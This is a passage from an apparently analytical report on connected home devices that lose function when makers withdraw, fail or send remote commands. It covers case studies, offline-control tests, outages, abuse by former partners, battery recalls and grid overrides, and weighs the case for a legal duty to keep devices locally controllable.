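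Futurehome advised owners to prepare before the trial ended, for example by setting their water heater's relay permanently to "On". A household that missed this advice could have had only cold water if the relay was off when the app locked, until someone switched it by hand. Futurehome could have avoided this risk by programming the relay to return to a suitable setting by itself. A rule on safe states would need to cover details like this.

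No court or consumer authority appears to have ruled on the fee. In the United States, a promise of no subscription would likely be compared with the Orkin case. However, FHSD Connect bought assets from a bankruptcy estate, and such a buyer may not be bound by the seller's promises. Many of the attached devices use the open standards Zigbee, Z-Wave and EnOcean, so some owners can keep them and buy another brand's hub, an option Gigaset's customers didn't have.

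### Lock-outs and updates

A solar inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that household appliances use. In mid-November 2024, inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in some American homes and displayed a message. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* dates the shutdown to November 15.

The cause is disputed. Deye told the German technology site heise online that it had not controlled the inverters remotely. According to heise online's *Photovoltaics*, Deye said that each inverter regularly checks whether it is authorised, and that the message appears automatically if the check fails. Deye also said that its distributors weren't allowed to sell the inverters in the United States because they lacked the required UL safety certification. But according to the Rossmann Group wiki, which campaigns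 for owners' rights, Deye deliberately disabled internet-connected inverters that it believed were unofficial imports, and it had an exclusive agreement with an American distributor.

The scale is just as uncertain. Deye said that "a few inverters" displayed the message, all of them in the United States, while BornCity's headline also lists Britain and Pakistan. Early reports that Sol-Ark inverters had failed seem to have been wrong. Sol-Ark, an American company whose devices contain Deye hardware, said the affected inverters were Deye-branded, although the message on their screens mentioned Sol-Ark.

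Whether the shutdown was a remote command or an automatic check matters for a legal duty because it affects whether owners can protect themselves by disconnecting the inverter beforehand. Disconnecting would block a remote command. It wouldn't stop a check that runs entirely inside the device, and it could cause a shutdown if the inverter needs a regular reply from a server. The wiki's claim that only connected inverters were affected suggests that disconnecting would have worked, but this is weak evidence from a site that had already taken a side.

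Deye's safety argument deserves some weight, since an uncertified inverter could be dangerous. But some of the complaints came from people who live off the grid and may depend on the inverter for all their household power. Cutting it off without notice can be dangerous too. Within days, EG4 Electronics (2024), a rival seller with a commercial reason to criticize Deye, condemned the "unauthorized disabling" of inverters.

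Sol-Ark offered the affected households a possible solution, even though it hadn't sold them the inverters. Deye told them to contact their seller or Deye itself about regulatory approval. A later warranty document from Deye (2025) excludes hybrid inverters installed in the United States, Canada, Puerto Rico or Mexico.

Echelon's update to its exercise machines is a clearer example of remote interference, because nobody disputes that the company sent it. The update ended offline use, including operation by hand. It also blocked QZ, an independent program that gave owners a form of local control and had connected the machines to other fitness services for more than five years. Some owners complained that the update had installed automatically without clear notice.

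### New cases in 2026

In the latest case, the company, Eight Sleep, is still in business and is replacing the failed hardware. Dent (2026), in *Eight Sleep is replacing older smart bed hubs*, reported on December 1 that some of the company's Pod smart mattress covers had stopped working in a "mass bricking" incident. A local mode might have kept the beds working if a server failure was the cause. But if a faulty update damaged the hub's software, the local mode could have failed too, and only a replacement or a way to restore the old software would have helped.

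Amazon faces two proposed class actions over older products. *Amazon Fire TV Stick 'Bricking' Class Action Lawsuit 2026* (Levine, 2026) describes a claim that the company made first- and second-generation Fire TV Sticks useless by ending software support, to push owners into buying new ones. In the second case, filed on July 23, the plaintiffs say that Amazon unfairly cut off older Kindle e-readers from digital content, according to *Amazon Illegally 'Bricked' Older Kindle Models, Class Action Suit Claims* (DeRicco, 2026). The allegations are unproven, but if either case reaches a judgment, it could give American owners a ruling on whether a maker may end support in this way, which the Revolv investigation did not.

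The streaming company Roku is leaving the smart-home market four years after it began selling cameras, doorbells, plugs and lights, but its customers haven't lost anything yet. Halfacree (2026) reports in *Media Streaming Giant Roku Exits the Smart Home Market* that Roku has promised continued support but hasn't said for how long. It had also removed its smart-home support pages while two of the products were still on sale at a deep discount. Someone who bought one of those would have had even less information than most of the shoppers in the FTC's study.

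### What each capability would have saved

The table shows whether each of the four capabilities would have prevented the main loss. "Partly" means the device could have kept running on its existing settings or schedules, but the owner couldn't have changed them from an app.

| Case | Hand operation | Home-network control | Freedom to disconnect | Manual shut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolv, 2016 | No | Yes | Partly | No |
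| Insteon, 2022 | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| VanMoof, 2023 | Yes, with a key or code | No | Yes | No |
| Gigaset, 2024 | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Deye, 2024 | Only if it overrode the lock-out | No | Disputed | No |
| Futurehome, 2025 | Owners already had it | Yes | Partly | No |
| Early Nests, 2025 | Owners already had it | Yes, inside the home | Owners already had it | No |
| Neato, 2025 | Owners probably had it | Yes | Partly | No |
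| Wemo, 2026 | Owners probably had it | Yes, as HomeKit users found | Partly | No |

VanMoof's riders are the only customers whose problem hand operation would clearly have solved. Hand operation also explains why the Nest closure did so little harm, since the thermostats, which were 11 to 14 years old, could still heat a house without Google's servers. If they had lacked a wall control, like the imaginary heating controller, their owners would have lost control of the heating when the app stopped working in October 2025, at the start of the heating season. The cases therefore understate how useful hand operation is, because people seldom report a shutdown that leaves the heating working.

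Home-network control would have saved the most products, keeping seven of the nine under app or hub control inside the home. This is a difficulty for supporters of a legal duty, because the precedents from garage doors and car doors support hand operation much more strongly than home-network control. However, a hub's basic function is to control other devices, so even a law that protected only basic functions would have to require home-network control for Revolv, Insteon and Futurehome hubs.

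A maker can sometimes add local control shortly before it withdraws. Consumer Reports' *The Last Hurrah* recommends that makers send devices a local interface before closing the servers, as Bose did with its speakers. It also suggests a final security update that might disable unused ports and developer access. Disabling these would make an abandoned device safer, but could also shut out volunteers who might otherwise repair it.

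A manual off switch wouldn't have prevented any of these losses, since all the owners wanted their devices to keep running. The argument for requiring one has to rest on fires, injuries, intruders and machines that won't stop.

Local control would not have prevented every loss. A Nest owner on holiday still needs an outside connection to turn down the heating at home. Local control doesn't supply security updates or new books for a Kindle, and it doesn't compensate a Futurehome customer for a broken promise. The Deye inverters are the hardest case, because the owner would have had to override a lockout that the maker had built into the device and defended on safety grounds. A legislature would have to decide in advance which lockouts owners may override.

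### How common the problem is

These cases show that makers leave customers with useless devices, but not how often. Nobody knows how many products stopped working without publicity because they had few owners, or because the owners threw them away without complaining. Journalists are more likely to notice a famous brand, a sudden fee or a group of angry customers, and cases outside Europe and North America are less likely to reach the English-language press.

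The same list can also make the problem look bigger than it is. It mixes hubs that no longer work with thermostats that lost an app after more than a decade. Press reports of a threatened closure can sound much like reports of a real one, but a threat should not be counted as a loss. In late 2025, for example, Consumer Reports' *Your Smart Devices Don't Have to Die Young* warned that Roomba vacuums might lose features or stop working because their maker was running out of money.

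We don't know what share of all connected devices lose their basic function before they wear out. We can't calculate it from a list of failures, because the list leaves out the products that still work. Without it, we can't work out how much adding keypads to smart locks would cost for each lock they keep usable.

A researcher could estimate the share of devices that stop working after their maker withdraws by choosing a sample before anyone knows which products will fail. The 184 products in the FTC's 2024 study would be a reasonable start. The researcher could buy one of each, test it every year with and without its server, and record which functions still work when operated by hand, over the home network, and after a long disconnection. If 18 had lost their basic function by 2034, the ten-year rate for the sample would be about 10%. Cheap unbranded devices would need a separate sample,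 because the FTC's list leans toward popular products.

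## How many devices work without the internet

Researchers can find out what a device does without its maker by cutting its internet connection and trying to use it. Few have done this, and the most complete count covers 41 devices.

### The 41-device test

Lazzaro, De Angelis and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Kettle Smarter Than a Hacker?*, connected 41 household devices and an Android phone to one Wi-Fi access point. They tested each device as follows:

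1. They picked two opposite states in the maker's app, such as on and off.
2. They set a firewall to keep the device off the internet while leaving the home network running.
3. A script tapped the app's buttons to switch the device between the two states.
4. A second program recorded traffic on the home network. If it recorded none, they concluded that the app could reach the device only through the cloud.

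Twenty-two devices failed this test. One of them, a Govee light strip, had a separate local interface for outside programs, which left 21 (51%) with no local connection. The results varied widely by type:

| Type | Tested | Had a local connection |
|---|---|---|
| Lights | 7 | 7 |
| Smart plugs | 2 | 2 |
| Robot vacuums | 4 | 3 |
| Cameras and baby monitors | 8 | 4 |
| Speakers | 4 | 2 |
| Kitchen appliances | 5 | 1 |
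| Video doorbells | 3 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 |

The 41 devices included no door locks or thermostats, so the test provides little evidence about the two products for which the case for a legal duty is strongest. The closest product tested was a garage door opener, which had a local connection.

The researchers concluded that the 21 devices didn't follow advice from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA advises that "essential features should continue to work with a loss of communications", and that a device should keep working if the cloud fails. This is a strict reading of the advice, since a kettle that can't be controlled by its app but still boils when someone presses the switch has arguably kept its essential feature. The researchers tested apps, not buttons, so the 51% is the share of devices that couldn't be controlled over the home network. The share that can't be operated by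 hand is probably much lower, since the 21 include a coffee maker, an air fryer and a bathroom scale. The researchers point out that some people can't reach a button, because of a disability or the device's location. That is a good reason to want local app control of an oven, but a weaker reason to want it for a scale.

The other 20 devices may not all be usable offline, because the test checked only for local traffic, not whether the devices carried out commands. The Revolv hub, for example, communicated locally but still stopped working when its cloud service was shut down.

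A second experiment, designed to find security flaws, gives better evidence that devices carried out local commands. In a replay attack, an intruder on the home network records a command, such as "open the garage door", and resends it later. Fifteen of the 20 devices carried out the resent command, including the garage door opener and a kettle. Fourteen of those still did so after a restart. The other, a TP-Link plug, agreed a new key with its app each time it restarted. TP-Link has since released a fix.

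Only five of the 41 devices had a local connection that withstood the attack. One was a Roomba vacuum that used TLS, the standard encryption for websites, so ordinary technology can secure a local connection. But a law that required home-network control without setting a security standard could let intruders control devices in many homes.

### Older and newer tests

In an earlier experiment, Yadav, Brown and colleagues unplugged a router from the internet for an hour while eight devices were using it, to see what users could still do (*Network Service Dependencies in Commodity Internet-of-Things Devices*, 2019). Only a smart plug and a Nest smoke alarm worked as usual. The Amazon and Google speakers responded to their wake words but could only tell the user to check the connection. The apps for the other four devices showed them as offline.

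The paper also lists a Hive thermostat among the devices that stopped working properly, although heating a room seems to require only local information. However, its equipment list includes a Hive hub and motion sensor but no thermostat, so this result is too uncertain to count as evidence that connected heating fails offline.

Some smaller findings are useful for designing a better test. The smoke alarm's app did not show that the alarm had lost its connection, so an owner who was away could have kept expecting phone alerts. When the researchers restarted the router, the Amazon speaker joined the university's open Wi-Fi network instead, so switching off a home router may not be enough to disconnect a device.

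Both experiments are now out of date. The first came before Matter, and the second used devices from when Matter was new, so local control may well be more common today. More recent research doesn't settle whether it is. In *CERTIoT-6G* (2026), researchers flooded a camera, a light and an environmental sensor with traffic. Only the sensor kept working during the flood, but all three recovered afterwards. The result bears on the Cyber Resilience Act's rule on availability after an incident, but it doesn't show what happens when the maker's server fails. *Security and Privacy Measurement on Chinese Consumer IoT Traffic* (2025) distinguishes control over the internet, over the home network and by hand, but it is a study of traffic and privacy. Buchmann worked from the manuals and web pages of three fridges and didn't disconnect any of them.

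### When someone else buys the maker's web address

Researchers have studied abandoned apps on a much larger scale than abandoned devices. In *When Apps Outlive Vendors*, Kang, Thomas and colleagues (2026) started with 4.07 million Android apps and used a language model to pick out about 95,000 that seemed to control connected devices. Of these, they kept the 61,500 that had left the Google Play store or had gone two years without an update by March 2025. When they checked 100 of the apps the model had picked by hand, a third were not device apps.

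They found security risks in 73.6% of the abandoned apps, almost always because an app seemed to contain a software component with a known flaw. This is weak evidence that abandonment makes apps less secure, because a manual check found that about half of the matches between components and flaws were wrong, and the same method flagged 69.8% of 500 popular apps that still received updates.

Abandoned and maintained apps differed much more clearly in where they sent data. The researchers found that 40.8% of the distinct destinations they could trace in abandoned apps were unreachable, on a blocklist or under new ownership, compared with 0.4% in maintained apps.

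A destination under new ownership can be dangerous, as the researchers explain with a hypothetical attack on a smart-home app:

1. The maker goes out of business and stops paying for its web address, which is written into the app.
2. An attacker finds the address in the app's code, sees that it has expired and buys it.
3. The attacker obtains a valid security certificate, as any owner of a web address can. The app doesn't check for the original maker's own certificate, so it trusts the new server.
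4. The app keeps sending its usual reports. These could show when people are at home, whether the front door is locked, and the names and email addresses of the people who share the account.

The attacker's server returns a normal status, so the household notices nothing. A volunteer could presumably use the same method to revive abandoned devices, because whoever owns the address a device contacts receives its traffic. The volunteers behind the Nest fix had to alter the thermostat's firmware instead, because Google still owned the address.

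Ownership records cost money, so the researchers used a sample of 1,000 addresses to estimate how often addresses change owners. Only about 250 had usable records, and about 14 of those had a new owner. These addresses appeared in 2,154 of the apps (3.5%). The true number of affected apps is probably higher, because the full list had 168,718 addresses. However, some of the new owners may be companies that bought the maker.

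These results don't show how many devices have stopped working, since large companies often abandon an app because they have replaced it with another. But apps seem to disappear faster than household hardware wears out. Of 37,783 device apps collected a few years earlier, 63% were no longer in the store and another 23% hadn't been updated for more than two years.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

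On October 19 and 20, 2025, many companies that rent servers from Amazon had problems for about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the software that maintains the internet address of a widely used database in Virginia. One copy of the software was running late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the database with no address.

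Eight Sleep's Pod mattress covers, which heat and cool a bed, were among the home products worst affected by the AWS outage. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* describes beds stuck at full heat or in a sitting position. The Pod has buttons for changing the temperature without a phone, but according to Tom's Guide's *5 surprising victims of the AWS outage*, they needed an internet connection. One owner quoted by Gizmodo unplugged her bed and still couldn't control it when she tried to restart it. Unplugging it was her only way to shut it off manually, and that doesn't lower a bed stuck at an angle.

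Other devices lost less:

- **Doorbells and speakers.** Owners of Ring doorbells and Alexa speakers reported that they weren't working, according to OPB's *Amazon cloud computing outage disrupts Snapchat, Ring and many other online services* (2025).
- **Home hubs.** In a user forum, *Is SmartThings having issues?* (2025), one owner wrote that some automatic routines still ran locally, but the app couldn't control the same devices.
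- **Resideo's home products.** Logging in to the First Alert app could take 90 seconds or longer. The company told owners that they could still control the devices by hand, according to Pingoru's *Resideo incident* (2025), a copy of its status notice.
- **A $700 litter box.** Its maker said that the Litter-Robot would perform all its functions and only the app might be slow. Tom's Guide reported that cats could still use it but that it didn't clean itself. If so, it had lost its basic function, since people buy it for the cleaning.

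Press reports and company notices are both poor ways to count failures. The Star's *How Amazon outage left smart homes not so smart after all* (2021) reported that an earlier Amazon outage left thousands of Americans without working fridges, vacuums and doorbells. Smart fridges don't normally need a connection to cool, so their owners had probably lost only screens and apps. Companies, meanwhile, can understate failures. While Ring's customers were reporting problems in October 2025, its status page read "No incidents reported today", according to Tom's Guide (2025).

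The Amazon outage provides less evidence about locks, but other failures show what a local fallback can do. Google tells owners of the Nest x Yale lock that when the lock is offline, the app won't work but the keypad will. Pingoru has also copied notices about three failures at what appears to be one lock service, Tedee. Pingoru's *Smart lock incident* (2023) reports that remote access failed for about nine hours, and its *Smart lock incident* (2025) reports a failure of 46 hours. The latest failure, in April 2026, lasted over ten and a half hours, according to Pingoru's *Smart lock incident* (2026). It was much smaller than the Amazon outage but comparable for the locks' owners. The service automatically switched to a Bluetooth-only mode, so owners at the door could still lock and unlock their doors.

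### What Eight Sleep changed

BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that Eight Sleep's chief executive apologised and promised to make the Pod "outage-proof". On October 22, the company announced Backup Mode, which lets the app control a Pod directly over Bluetooth, and began sending it to third-, fourth- and fifth-generation Pods. According to Eight Sleep's *Making the Pod outage-proof*, owners in this mode can turn the bed on or off, change the temperature, flatten the base and stop an alarm. They can't set new alarms, and the bed doesn't start by itself at bedtime.

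Eight Sleep made the change quickly, which suggests that the hardware could have worked without the cloud all along. This is some evidence that local control can be cheap to add when a product already has Bluetooth, although the company hasn't said what the work cost.

Backup Mode is still a limited form of local control. It relies on the app, and Eight Sleep doesn't say whether the Pod's own buttons now work offline. The mode starts automatically after a Pod has had no Wi-Fi for five minutes, a feature the company planned for a second update. But if the cloud fails while the Wi-Fi is working, Eight Sleep's staff have to switch the mode on, and if the company went bankrupt, there might be nobody to do that. Owners could perhaps start the mode themselves by turning off their routers, if the app still opened without the company's servers.

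### A test that would settle it

None of these studies measured how many devices a person can operate by hand, how many still work after months offline, or how many have a manual shut-off. One laboratory could measure all three within about six months.

The sample could have 400 products, 100 from each class in the outline of a legal duty: locks and powered doors; heating and cooking; lights, plugs and large appliances; and cameras and speakers. The laboratory would pick them at random from products sold in shops and online marketplaces, including unbranded ones, with popular models more likely to be picked. The margin of error for each class would be about 10 percentage points either way. A random sample of 41 would have a margin of about 15 points, but Lazzaro and colleagues didn't choose their sample of 41 at random.

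Before testing, the laboratory would publish the basic function of each product. It would then put each one through the steps of the compliance test outlined for a legal duty, from the unplugged internet cable to the contradictory remote command, with three additions:

- The tester first uses the device with a normal connection, for comparison.
- In one extra step, the internet works but a firewall blocks the maker's servers and any it rents. This is the closest to a shutdown.
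- When the router is off, no open network is in range.

The tester for hand operation would be someone with no phone or account who had never used the product. Each capability would get its own score:

| Capability | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand operation | The tester can use the basic function and change its main setting | The function runs, but the tester can't change the setting | The function stops |
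| Home-network control | An app or hub works both without the internet and with the maker's servers blocked, even after a new login | It works in only one of these cases, or until the app logs out | It doesn't work |
| Freedom to disconnect | The basic function survives ninety days offline and the reset | It survives the ninety days but not the reset | It fails within ninety days |
| Manual shut-off | A physical control stops the device, and remote commands can't restart it | The tester has to unplug it or remove the battery | The tester can't stop it |

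The laboratory shouldn't add up the four scores, because a good off switch doesn't help someone whose lock won't open. On the night of the Amazon outage, a Pod would apparently have scored zero for both hand operation and home-network control, and one for manual shut-off. The laboratory would have to record Backup Mode separately, because it uses Bluetooth rather than the home network.

The results would show how much difference a legal duty would make. If 95 of the 100 locks and powered doors scored two for hand operation, most makers would already comply, so the duty would cost little but protect few extra buyers. If only 60 did, many more makers would have to redesign their products, and many more people would gain the ability to open their doors by hand.

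## When a local override could make people less safe

A local override lets anyone within reach of a device control it. This is usually the owner, but it could also be a burglar, a violent partner or someone who ignores a fire warning. If thousands of households override their thermostats on the same hot afternoon, they may overload the electricity grid. Some of these dangers depend on where the maker puts the control and what it does, while others may justify letting a remote command overrule the local one.

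### Intruders, guests and reset buttons

An attacker gains much less from a switch that stops a device than from a button that gives them control of it. The risk also depends on whether the attacker can reach the switch or button without entering the home.

| | Stops the device or changes a setting | Takes the device over |
|---|---|---|
| Control inside the home | A guest turns off the heating, and the household turns it back on | A guest resets a camera, links it to their own phone and keeps watching after they leave |
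| Control outside the home | A burglar switches off a doorbell camera | A burglar resets the lock and opens the door |

An indoor off switch adds little risk, because anyone who can reach it could also unplug the device or carry the camera away. An indoor reset button is more dangerous, because its effects can last after the person who pressed it has left. A maker can require the person to hold the button down for half a minute, and can design the device to erase its stored data and show for several weeks that it has been reset. Outdoors, a lock or camera needs neither control.

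A guest who has the Wi-Fi password may be able to control a device without pressing a button on it, as the replay attacks by Lazzaro and colleagues showed. California law requires makers to give connected devices reasonable security, which they can do with a unique password or a login that the user must set up. But the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 898 describes this password rule as applying to logins from outside the home network. A law that required devices to allow control over the home network should also require a secure login there.

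British car chargers have some of the most detailed rules on physical attack, perhaps because many are mounted on outside walls. Under the UK Government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, a home charger sold since December 30, 2022 must have a protective boundary around its internal parts. It must alert the owner if anyone tries to breach this boundary and keep a dated record of the attempt. The maker can't leave test ports exposed and must protect the controls the owner uses.

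The charger must also check that nobody has altered its software. If it finds an unauthorised change, it must tell the owner and use the network for nothing else. A separate rule requires the charger to be able to charge a car while disconnected, so a suspected attack shouldn't leave the owner stranded. These rules are a good model for heating and locks, but they make the right to unlock harder to use, because an owner who installed independent software could trigger the same response as an intruder.

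### A former partner with the app

Abusers, as well as companies, can send remote commands to home devices. In 2018, the New York Times interviewed more than 30 people, including victims, lawyers and shelter workers, about abuse through smart-home products. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 50* (2025) repeats some of their accounts. Women told shelters that their air conditioning turned itself on and off, that the code on the front door changed every day, and that the doorbell rang when nobody was there. The devices often stayed in the house after the abuser had left. The committee's *SB 1000* (2024) describes an abuser who remotely unlocked a victim's home and car, then used this in a custody dispute as evidence that she was an unfit parent.

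It is hard to tell how common this is. California's legislators cited a finding that 97% of domestic violence programmes report abusers misusing technology, but that doesn't measure the share of victims affected. The privacy group Oakland Privacy told them that 18% of the 35,145 calls to a national hotline in 2022 (about 6,300) involved some digital abuse, but many of those calls may have been about phones or tracking devices. Neither figure shows how often abusers use a thermostat or a lock.

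California's answer is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 50* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Local News Matters. A survivor can use it to remove an abuser from a device as follows:

1. The survivor, or someone acting for them, sends a request to the company that manages the account. It names the devices and the person to remove.
2. They attach evidence of the abuse, such as a restraining order, a police report or a signed statement from a doctor or social worker. They don't need a conviction.
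3. They also show that they alone have legal possession or control of the device.
4. Within two business days, the company must either end the abuser's access or explain how to reset the device. The reset must work for anyone who is physically next to the device, without a PIN or password.

The company can't charge for this or tell the abuser about it. An earlier draft let companies notify the abuser if they told the survivor when, but the Assembly committee proposed banning the notice. A company that breaks the law, or an abuser who keeps using access that a company has cut off, can owe up to $2,500 per violation for each device.

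The law leaves some victims out. Someone who still lives with the abuser often cannot show exclusive possession. The law also excludes devices that are more than ten years old or no longer supported, so if a maker ends support but leaves its servers running, the abuser's app may still work and the company has no duty to cut off their access. Even a survivor who qualifies may have to wait through a weekend for the company to act.

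### When a local override helps a victim

If a woman's former husband turns off her heating from across town, a thermostat dial lets her turn it back on immediately, without any paperwork. But if he can reverse her change a minute later, she could be getting up all night to reset it. The test in the outline of a legal duty requires a manual control to override a contradictory remote command. It should also require the manual setting to hold until someone at the device releases it.

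A 2024 California law, SB 1394, sets a similar rule for cars. It requires a control inside the car that lets the driver stop others from tracking its location through an app. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code*, the control can't require a password, though the carmaker may ask for the phone number linked to the account. Only a driver inside the car can turn the tracking back on.

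The Assembly committee had argued that drivers needed this more urgently than people at home. It reasoned that during the two-day wait, someone at home might be able to cover a camera, unplug an appliance or change the Wi-Fi password, but a woman who fled by car on the Friday before Memorial Day could be tracked for five days. The committee was only partly right about homes, because a door lock or a wired thermostat can't be unplugged.

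An abuser who lives in the home can use the same controls as the victim to turn down the heating or switch off a camera she installed for protection. Banning local controls would hardly stop him, since he can cut the power anyway. A reset could harm her more than an override, because it might remove her from the account and erase records that she needs as evidence. Makers should therefore keep the two separate, so that turning a dial doesn't delete anyone's account. A company that receives an SB 50 request should, if it can, remove the abuser's access itself before suggesting a reset.

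For cars, the committee suggested a way to deal with abusers who use the override themselves. Pressing the control would have cut all remote access for at least seven days, giving a victim time to reach safety and then send in documents to prove her case. If no documents arrived and the registered owner reported a mistake, the carmaker could restore the connection. An abuser who pressed the control would therefore have had to produce evidence to keep the car disconnected. The same process could work for a shared camera or lock account, but using a thermostat dial shouldn't require documents.

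Alerts are a harder problem because the account holder could be the victim of a burglar or the person a victim is escaping from. The British charger rules address the first danger by requiring a message to the owner when someone tampers with the device. California's car law addresses the second by forbidding any message to the account holder when a driver turns off location tracking (Public.Law, *Vehicle Code section 28244*). When someone uses an indoor override, a home device could show a light or a dated notice on the device itself, visible to the people living with it, and send no message. A break-in at an outdoor charger could still trigger a remote alert.

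The car rule also shows that adding an override to existing products can be slow. Carmakers had until July 1, 2026 to update older cars that could receive suitable software. *SB 719* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) quotes their trade group's objection that developing a model starts nearly a decade before it reaches the road, and that a rushed update could impair navigation or driver assistance. The Governor of California (2026) signed SB 719 on June 30, one day before the deadline.

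Cars up to the 2027 model year now have until July 1, 2027 to get the control, and those from 2028 to 2030 must get it as soon as practicable after sale. Both groups are excused if the change is technologically infeasible. Every new car needs the control from the 2031 model year, according to a summary by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026). In CalMatters' *Tech devices in California's new cars create thorny political issues* (2026), the columnist Dan Walters doubts that anyone can say when cars will have it, "if ever". The delay is a good reason to apply a home-device duty to new designs first, even though a thermostat is much simpler than a car.

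### When the maker drains the battery

A remote command can also protect people from their own device. On November 13, 2025, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a recall of about 10,500 Tesla Powerwall 2 units, home batteries that can power a house during a blackout. They were sold between November 2020 and December 2022. According to CPSC's *Tesla Recalls Powerwall 2 AC Battery Power Systems* (2025), faulty cells could overheat. Tesla had received 22 reports of overheating, including six of smoke and five of fire. The damage was minor and nobody was hurt.

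Before replacing the batteries, Tesla remotely drained the affected ones that were online, and the recall notice told owners to make sure their system was connected. Tesla later reported that it had drained nearly all the affected American units this way and was sending technicians to the rest. Solar panels would keep producing electricity, but households would have no backup power from the battery until a replacement arrived.

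Electrek's *Tesla faces class action over Powerwall recall* describes a proposed class action in Florida, Brown v. Tesla, which claims that the company left people without the backup power they had paid for and was slow to replace the batteries. The complaint objects to draining the batteries "rather than immediately providing full refunds or prompt replacement". This argument is mainly about what Tesla owed its customers afterwards, and it doesn't show that leaving the batteries charged would have been safe.

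A recall of LG home batteries in Australia shows the risk when a company has to rely on owners to act. In an undated notice, *Consumers urged to immediately check for recalled LG solar batteries*, Australia's consumer regulator, the ACCC, told people to switch off recalled batteries at once. About 8,000 at-risk batteries were still in homes, and nobody had located about 6,000 of them. Some were inside systems sold under other brands, so owners may not have known they had an LG battery. Product Safety Australia later counted 15 incidents of property damage, including one that destroyed a house in Victoria.

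Nearly five years after the recall began, LG was still looking for batteries. SolarQuotes' *LG Home Battery Recall Continues* gives LG's figures for October 15, 2025. In the part of the recall that offered replacements, 931 of 7,840 batteries remained unfixed, and LG knew the location of only 24 of them. In the part that relied on diagnostic software, 1,358 of 9,928 remained unfixed, and LG had located 64 of them. The comparison with Tesla isn't exact, because the products and the way companies sold them differ. But a maker that can reach a battery online has an advantage over one that has to find its owner through advertisements.

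The LG case is also evidence for a manual shut-off. Some owners had received software that was supposed to detect a battery at risk and shut it down. One Step Off The Grid reported that a battery with that software then caught fire in a Townsville home, and that the regulator urged everyone who had the update to switch off their batteries by hand. Switching off by hand was the quickest protection left because the remote fix was now in doubt.

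The case for letting owners refuse a battery shutdown seems weak when the danger is a house fire. A fire can spread to people who never accepted the risk, such as children, tenants and neighbours, and owners can't inspect the cells to judge how dangerous they are. Still, five reported fires among 10,500 batteries is about one in 2,100, and someone who needs electricity for medical equipment in an area with frequent storms might reasonably prefer that risk to a blackout with no backup.

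The case for letting makers decide alone is also weak. Deye too gave a safety reason for its inverter shutdown, but it had a commercial interest in blocking unofficial imports. An independent safety authority should have to confirm the danger before the maker acts, or within a few days afterward if waiting would be unsafe. The maker should do no more than the danger requires, and should warn people who depend on the device so they can arrange another supply.

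Owners should also get a deadline for the replacement and payment for what they lose while they wait. LG promised to compensate Australians whose bills rose while their batteries were off. Tesla's *Electrical safety recall* (2026) offers Australians only a case-by-case review of lost energy savings. A maker that had to pay for each month of delay would have a stronger reason to replace the batteries quickly.

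A manual shut-off doesn't conflict with a recall, because the owner and the maker both want to be able to stop the device. Disconnecting the device from the internet interferes with a recall, because the maker can't drain a battery that is offline. The owner can switch the battery off by hand, but that isn't quite as good as draining it, because the cells stay charged. For large batteries, a law could let owners disconnect but require the maker to keep a way of contacting them about recalls, such as a postal address or phone number.

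### Heat pumps, chargers and the grid

A grid operator may send remote commands even to devices that are working perfectly, because too many of them are drawing power at once. Britain, California and Germany differ on whether the owner should be able to refuse.

Britain requires home car chargers to be able to respond to signals from the grid. By default, a new charger must avoid charging on weekdays from 8 to 11 a.m. and from 4 to 10 p.m. The owner can change these hours, charge during them, and override a command sent to help the grid. The main exception is that the charger must refuse an override that could endanger someone. Chargers must also be able to charge without a network connection, which is one of the clearest examples of a law that already requires a home device to keep its basic function offline.

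However, the rule doesn't require a button. The Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Complying with the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2022) confirms that a phone app or a website can serve as the charger's controls. It adds that the regulations don't specify what the charger must do offline beyond being able to charge. Suppose an owner plugs in at six in the evening, the maker's server is down, and the app is the only control. A charger that waited until ten o'clock would arguably comply, even if the owner needed to drive to a hospital at eight. A switch inside the house would keep the override away from passers-by, as an app does, and would work without the server.

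In 2008, California officials planned to require thermostats whose settings a utility could change in an emergency, with no way for the household to override them, but they dropped the plan. Unlike the Colorado lock-out, which affected only customers who had joined a programme, the rule would have covered people who had not agreed to let a utility control their thermostats.

In Germany, Section 14a of the Energy Industry Act lets grid operators limit the power that heat pumps and car chargers draw. A limit can be much milder than a shutdown. If an operator held a 7-kilowatt charger to 4 kilowatts for two hours, the car would receive 8 kilowatt-hours instead of 14, and most drivers could make up the difference later in the night. Heating is harder to delay, particularly in a badly insulated house in January.

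### What overrides cost the grid

The harm depends on how many people override and when. Suppose each of the 22,000 thermostats in the Colorado lock-out cut demand by one kilowatt, or 22 megawatts in total. If 20% of customers overrode the command, the reduction would fall to 17.6 megawatts, and the utility would need 27,500 customers to get back to 22 megawatts. If half overrode it, the utility would need 44,000.

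More generally, if a share *r* of customers override, the utility has to enrol 1/(1 − *r*) times as many people to get the same saving. When *r* is low, it needs few extra customers. The one kilowatt and the percentages here are illustrative, and a regulator would need measured rates from real programmes. An average over a summer could mislead, because people probably override most often on the hottest days, when the grid most needs the saving.

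If 100,000 British car chargers all started at 10 p.m., drawing 7 kilowatts each, demand would jump by 700 megawatts. The regulations therefore make each charger wait a random period of up to ten minutes by default, which spreads the increase out to about 70 megawatts a minute. Owners can cancel the delay, and if 5% did, demand would still jump by 35 megawatts at 10 p.m. But few are likely to go to the charger just to save a few minutes, so the grid gets most of the benefit even though the delay is optional.

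A utility can also pay people not to override. For example, it could give customers a credit for each event they complete without turning the dial. Someone who is a little warm would have a reason to wait, but someone who is ill could still cool the room. This seems better than a lock-out for ordinary shortages, although it might not save enough electricity in a severe one.

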